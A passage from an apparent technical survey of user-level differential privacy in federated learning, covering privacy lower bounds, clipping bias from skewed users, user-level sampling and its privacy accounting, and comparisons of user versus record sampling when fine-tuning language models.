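*DP-FedPGN* (2025) uses client-level privacy and searches for flat regions of the overall loss, where small changes to the model, such as added noise, do little harm. Earlier methods had each client search for a flat region of its own loss, which may be in a different place when clients' data differ. Clients don't have access to the overall gradient, so the method estimates it from the change between successive global models. The privacy guarantee already covers those models, so this uses no extra privacy budget. In loss plots for clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, the global model is in a flatter region than the one produced by DP-FedSAM, an earlier method, though flatness is only an indirect sign of accuracy.

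Fewer tests vary how much clients' data differ under client-level privacy. *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-Level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (2025) did so on CIFAR-10 and found that its method, GDPFed+, still improved accuracy when clients' data differed. The clients were in three groups, each with a different fixed ε, so the experiment combines differences in data with differences in privacy.

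### A cost that no method can avoid

Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, proved a lower limit on the error of any user-level private method at a fixed ε. Their main subject is training with faulty or hostile clients, but the result also covers the case where every client is honest. For some problem of the kind they study, the expected squared length of the final gradient is then at least of order

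d · G² · ln(1/δ) / (ε² · n²),

where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of clients and G² measures how much the clients' gradients differ from their average. If clients become twice as different, it takes twice as many of them to keep the bound the same.

The formula doesn't include the number of records per client because, in the worst case, a client's records are all copies of one point, and extra copies add no information. The gains that Levy and colleagues get from extra records depend on users being nearly alike, which isn't true in this worst case.

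The limit applies to strongly convex losses and to ε below 1, so it can't be used to predict a neural network's accuracy. It describes the hardest datasets with a given G, and real datasets may be easier.

### When heavy users are also unusual

If users differ and some have far more records than others, the heavy users may also be the unusual ones. In the Zipf example with 100 users and a = 0.5, the ten heaviest users hold 27 percent of the records. Suppose the model is a single number, the other 90 users' data fit best at 0 and the ten heaviest users' data fit best at 1, with squared error as the loss. Before adding noise, one gradient step per round leads to these solutions:

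| Training rule | Where the model settles |
|---|---|
| Every record counts equally | 0.27 |
| Cap of 250 records per user | 0.13 |
| Every user counts equally, no clipping | 0.10 |
| Per-user clipping, C = 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Per-user clipping, C = 0.1 | 0.01 |

Weighting users equally reduces heavy users' influence because there are few of them, and clipping reduces it further because their gradients are large. Neither change would move the solution if all users had the same optimum. Zhang and colleagues compare clipping to a data-dependent learning rate, which makes training solve a somewhat different problem from the intended one. Taking several local steps can make this worse. If heavy users take more steps per epoch, they drift further towards their own optimum, and clipping shortens their updates more.

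The right solution is 0.27 if the target is the average over records and 0.10 if it is the average over users. Clipping gives neither, and ε does not measure the error. Raising C to 0.9 would bring the clipped solution back to 0.10 but would also make the noise nine times as large as at C = 0.1. None of the federated experiments above gave heavy users systematically different data from other users, so the size of this effect in a trained network is unknown.

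Kato and colleagues suggest adapting methods that group similar clients and train a model for each group, so that unusual users don't have to share one model with everyone else. They warn that preserving the user-level guarantee is not simple. One way to keep the sensitivity at C is to have each user choose a group based on their own data and the published models, and contribute at most C across all groups. The server would also have to divide by fixed numbers rather than the true group sizes, which depend on private choices.

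Small groups would still be a problem. With σ = 5, the average update of a group of ten heavy users would have noise of 0.5C on each coordinate, ten times as much as in the average over all 100 users.

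## What is gained by sampling a fraction of the users in each round?

ULDP-AVG trains on every user in every round, so every round adds to every user's privacy loss. User-level sampling instead trains on a random fraction of the users in each round. An attacker can't tell whether a given person took part in a given round, and this uncertainty lowers ε substantially at a fixed noise multiplier σ. But the noise is also averaged over fewer users, and at a fixed ε most of the apparent gain disappears, so the main remaining benefit is less computation.

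### One draw for all silos

Kato and colleagues add sampling to ULDP-AVG with three changes:

1. At the start of each round, the server includes each user with probability q, independently of the others. This is called Poisson sampling.
2. The server sets the weights of all other users to zero in every silo. (The published pseudocode zeroes the users who were drawn, but the text describes the opposite.)
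3. The server divides the noisy sum by q·U·S instead of U·S, where U is the number of users and S the number of silos. The average update then has the same expected value as without sampling.

With 100 users and q = 0.1, a typical round has between 7 and 13 users, but the server always divides by the expected 10 because the sensitivity proof requires a fixed divisor.

Kato and colleagues require one draw of users for all silos because the standard theorem assumes that a user is wholly absent from a round with probability 1 − q. If five silos each made their own draw at q = 0.1, a user with records in all of them would be sampled by at least one silo in 41 percent of rounds. Treating this as q = 0.41 gives an ε of about 3.9 after 100 rounds at σ = 5, compared with 0.84 for a common draw. The higher figure overstates the privacy loss, because the user would usually appear in only one silo and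 with only part of their weight. A tailored analysis could account for this, but a common draw makes it unnecessary.

The lower ε applies only to people who don't know which users were drawn. Kato and colleagues let the server know this, so it can learn more about users than an outsider who receives the final model. At σ = 5, a user drawn in 10 of 100 rounds has an ε of about 2.8 against the server.

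A silo that receives its weights in the clear can skip the users whose weight is zero, but it also learns who was drawn. The encrypted weighting protocol hides the draw by having the server send an encrypted zero for those users, which the silo can't distinguish from any other weight. The silo must then train on all its users and encrypt all their updates, so sampling saves it no work.

Kato and colleagues also describe a way to hide from the server which users are sampled. For each user, the server prepares P encrypted entries, one containing the real weight and the rest containing zeros. The silo retrieves one entry through oblivious transfer, a protocol that doesn't reveal to the server which entry the silo took. This method allows only sampling rates of the form 1/P, such as 1/2 or 1/10, and its overhead grows with the number of users.

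### The gain at a fixed noise multiplier

For one round at a whole-number order α of at least 2, Kato and colleagues give this bound on the Rényi loss:

ρ(α) ≤ 1/(α−1) · ln[ 1 + 2q² · (α choose 2) · min{2(e^(1/σ²) − 1), e^(1/σ²)} + Σ_{j=3}^{α} 2q^j · (α choose j) · e^(j(j−1)/(2σ²)) ].

The losses add up over T rounds and convert to ε as before. The factor q² in the first term is the source of the gain, since halving a small q cuts that term to a quarter. The remaining terms make the bound loose at σ = 5. Kato and colleagues note that numerical methods are tighter, and the usual formula for Poisson sampling is

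ρ(α) = 1/(α−1) · ln Σ_{k=0}^{α} (α choose k) · (1−q)^(α−k) · q^k · e^(k(k−1)/(2σ²)).

The table gives the results of both formulas for 100 rounds at σ = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. It also gives the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate of the average update, which is σC/(qU).

| q | ε, first bound | ε, second formula | Noise, 100 users | Noise, 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 0.05C | 0.0005C |
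| 0.5 | 14.1 | 4.9 | 0.1C | 0.001C |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.84 | 0.5C | 0.005C |

At q = 0.5 the first bound is worse than the value without sampling, although sampling can't weaken the guarantee. An analyst who used only that bound would wrongly conclude that it's better to train on everyone. At q = 0.1 the two formulas differ by a factor of almost four, so an ε for a sampled run is hard to interpret unless the accounting method is also reported.

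In the second formula, ε falls almost thirteenfold as q drops from 1 to 0.1, while the noise rises tenfold. With 10,000 users, the noise at q = 0.1 is still only 0.005C per coordinate, so sampling seems worthwhile. With 100 users, the noise is 0.5C per coordinate, and the whole signal comes from ten users.

### Most of the gain disappears at a fixed ε

Without sampling, the two bell curves that an attacker must tell apart lie μ = √T/σ standard deviations apart. With sampling, many rounds and a large σ, the distance is approximately

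μ ≈ q√T/σ.

For small μ, ε grows roughly in proportion to it, so to leading order ε grows as q√T/σ. Reaching a chosen μ therefore takes a noise multiplier of σ = q√T/μ. The noise on each coordinate of the average update is then

σC/(qU) = √T · C/(μU),

which doesn't contain q. Sampling a tenth of the users allows a tenth of the noise, but the server then divides by a tenth as many users.

For example, the run with q = 0.1 and σ = 5 has an ε of 0.84 and noise of 50C/U. A run that uses everyone reaches the same ε with σ of about 48, which gives noise of 48C/U. Adding more noise without sampling could therefore have achieved nearly all of the improvement in ε from 10.7 to 0.84.

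The approximation fails when σ is small. The next table lists the σ required at each sampling rate, calculated from the second formula with ε fixed at 2.8 and 100 rounds.

| q | σ by the approximation | σ needed | Noise on the average update | User updates over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15.8C/U | 100U |
| 0.5 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 16.1C/U | 50U |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 18.8C/U | 10U |
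| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 73C/U | U |

Sampling half the users in each round halves the work and barely increases the noise. Sampling a tenth of them (q = 0.1) cuts the work to a tenth, with 19 percent more noise than using all users. At q = 0.01 the noise is more than four times as high as with all users, because each user then takes part about once in the whole run, and a small σ does little to hide that one appearance.

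*Subsampling is not Magic* (2024) proves the same cancellation for DP-SGD, the record-level method, in the limit of many steps. In its numerical experiments outside that limit, smaller sampling rates gave increasingly noisy gradients. In every case studied, larger rates gave a better trade-off between privacy and utility but required more computation.

Sampling adds its own error because the sampled users may not represent the rest. If every user's clipped update has length C and a fraction q of the U users is sampled, the sampled average typically differs from the average over all users by √((1−q)/(qU)) · C. At q = 0.1, this error is 0.3C with 100 users and 0.03C with 10,000, and it is zero when everyone takes part.

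Sampling reduces the computation in each round, so the same total computation allows more rounds. Ten rounds with everyone at σ = 5 and 100 rounds with q = 0.1 at σ = 1.9 each give ε = 2.8 and require 10U user updates. The sampled run accumulates 19 percent more noise relative to the total distance the model can move, but it recalculates the direction of training 100 times instead of ten. A neural network that can't be trained in ten steps needs those extra rounds, and running 100 rounds with everyone would take ten times as much computation.

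### The Creditcard and MNIST runs

Kato and colleagues tested sampling a fraction q of the users in each round. They used Creditcard with 1,000 users, at q = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, and MNIST with 10,000 users, at the same rates except 0.7. On Creditcard, smaller q gave a lower ε but also lower accuracy. They considered the loss acceptable at q = 0.7 and suggested that the best rate may depend on the setting. On MNIST, ε fell just as much but accuracy suffered less. They report the results as curves, without exact differences in accuracy.

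Kato and colleagues attribute the smaller loss on MNIST to its larger number of users. The lengths of the noise vectors support this. The table gives these lengths for the average update, whose own length is at most about C.

| q | ε after 100 rounds | Creditcard, 1,000 users | MNIST, 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 0.32C | 0.07C |
| 0.7 | 7.1 | 0.45C | not run |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 0.63C | 0.14C |
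| 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.1C | 0.24C |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 3.2C | 0.71C |

The MNIST model has five times as many parameters as the Creditcard model, which lengthens its noise vector, but MNIST also has ten times as many users, which shortens it by more. Even at q = 0.1, the noise in one MNIST round is shorter than the longest possible update. On Creditcard, the two lengths are equal at about q = 0.3.

All these runs used σ = 5, so ε varied with the sampling rate. They show that accuracy falls slowly as ε shrinks when there are many users, but not that sampling is a better way to shrink ε than raising σ. On Creditcard, training on everyone with σ = 7.1 would give the same ε as q = 0.7 with σ = 5, and the same noise on the average update. Comparing those two settings would have measured the effect of sampling itself.

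### Heavy users and missing classes

The server makes one draw per user, so a heavy user's records are either all present or all absent in a round. With record-level sampling at the same rate, a user with 1,345 records would have about 134 of them in every batch, so an observer could always assume that the user was present.

The number of records used in each round varies more, however. In the Zipf example with 100 users, 25,000 records and a = 0.5, a round at q = 0.1 uses 2,500 records on average, with a standard deviation of about 920. The standard deviation under an even split is 750, so the skew adds fairly little. Sampling single records at the same rate would give a standard deviation of 47. When a round leaves out the heaviest users, its updates are based on fewer records and are less accurate.

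A small sample of users can also miss entire classes. Suppose each of 100 MNIST users has images of two digits chosen at random, and each round samples each user with probability q = 0.1. The chance that no sampled user has a given digit is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, so an average round lacks 1.3 of the ten digits. Training in that round makes the model less likely to predict the missing digits, and later rounds must undo this. With 10,000 users, a round samples about 1,000, and a missing digit is practically impossible.

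Even when all the digits are present, averaging over fewer users cancels less of the part of each update that is specific to that user's data. If these parts point in random directions, their average keeps about 32 percent of their individual length with ten users in a round, compared with 10 percent when all 100 take part. Sampling therefore worsens the problem of differently distributed users in the setting where ULDP-AVG already struggled. Kato and colleagues' sampling runs on MNIST used 10,000 users, so they didn't test this case.

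### Sampling users or sampling records

Instead of sampling users, a central party that holds all the data can cap each user's records, sample individual records from what remains and rely on group privacy. Two studies from 2024 compared this method with sampling users when fine-tuning language models (continuing to train an existing model on new text). They gave the methods different names, but *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting* (2025) points out that they studied the same two algorithms.

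Sampling users can need less noise than sampling records. Suppose N users hold equal numbers of records and neither method clips anything. To leading order, at the same μ and number of steps T, the noise on the average gradient is √T · L/(μN) for both methods, but L differs. It is the greatest length of a single record's gradient when sampling records, and the greatest length of a gradient averaged over one user's sampled records when sampling users, which is never longer. If a single record's gradient is about 10 long and a user's average over 100 records is about 1.4 long, sampling users needs about a seventh of the noise. The advantage disappears if all of a user's records push the model in the same direction.

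Sampling records instead of users has the advantage of spreading each user's contribution more evenly across batches. If a user has 32 records and each is sampled at a rate of 10 percent, about one to five of them appear in a typical batch. If users are sampled at that rate and all their records are taken, the same person contributes either 32 records or none. Privacy loss grows faster than in proportion to the contribution, so rare large contributions lead to more privacy loss than frequent small ones. The difference matters most when σ is small, which is also where the leading-order formula fails. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this result for Rényi accounting at whole-number orders.

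They also tested both methods on a model with 350 million parameters, giving each the same number of gradient computations per step. The datasets were Stack Overflow, with 136 million posts by 342,477 people, and CC-News, with 708,241 articles from 8,759 websites, each of which counted as a user. On Stack Overflow, sampling users did at least as well as sampling records in every setting, and its lead was largest at small ε and large computing budgets. On CC-News, it did better in many settings but not all. In further tests on CC-News at ε = 4, extra computation improved results more when sampling users, while extra users improved results more when sampling records.

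Two features of these experiments make their privacy figures less reliable. For CC-News, the main results calculate ε as if the dataset had ten times as many websites as it does. For both datasets, the experiments set the noise for random sampling but trained on shuffled batches of fixed size. Shuffling can give weaker privacy than random sampling, and Charles and colleagues warn against reporting such figures for sensitive data.

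Their results on how to divide limited computation between users and records per user bear more directly on skew. On Stack Overflow at ε = 4, it was best to raise the number of users per step to 512 before taking more than one record from each. Using 4,096 users with 64 records each, instead of the 1,000 users with 256 records each in earlier federated experiments, gave a lower error for about the same computation. Extra records from heavy users therefore helped less than records from more people.

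Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 (125 million parameters) on skewed data in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*. In the Enron e-mails, the median sender has two training records, the average is 13.2 and the maximum is 5,049. The second dataset, BookSum, contains book summaries, with each book treated as a user. The table shows perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text (lower is better).

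| ε | Enron, sampling records | Enron, sampling users | BookSum, sampling records | BookSum, sampling users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |

Sampling users was better in seven of the eight comparisons, but by less than 1 percent each time. How each user's records were chosen mattered more. When sampling users on Enron at ε = 1, random passages from a sender's combined e-mails gave a perplexity of 34.01, while always taking the shortest e-mails gave 35.68. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that their version of record sampling may have been at a disadvantage because it repeated the records of users who had fewer than the cap. The median sender had two e-mails, so this affected many people.

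Ganesh and Charles (2025) report a follow-up to the first study in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*. Sampling users was again better in most cases, except on CC-News when the computing budget was small or the privacy requirement was strict. The result under strict privacy conflicts with the 2024 results, in which sampling users did especially well at small ε, so the ranking on CC-News remains uncertain.

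They also point out that random sampling isn't feasible when the participants are phones, because a server can't count on a chosen phone being available. Hospitals and banks are nearly always available, so the server in a cross-silo system can sample users at random, as the privacy accounting assumes. Sampling records after capping the number per user is harder in a cross-silo system, because the silos would have to agree on which of a user's records to keep without revealing how many each silo holds.
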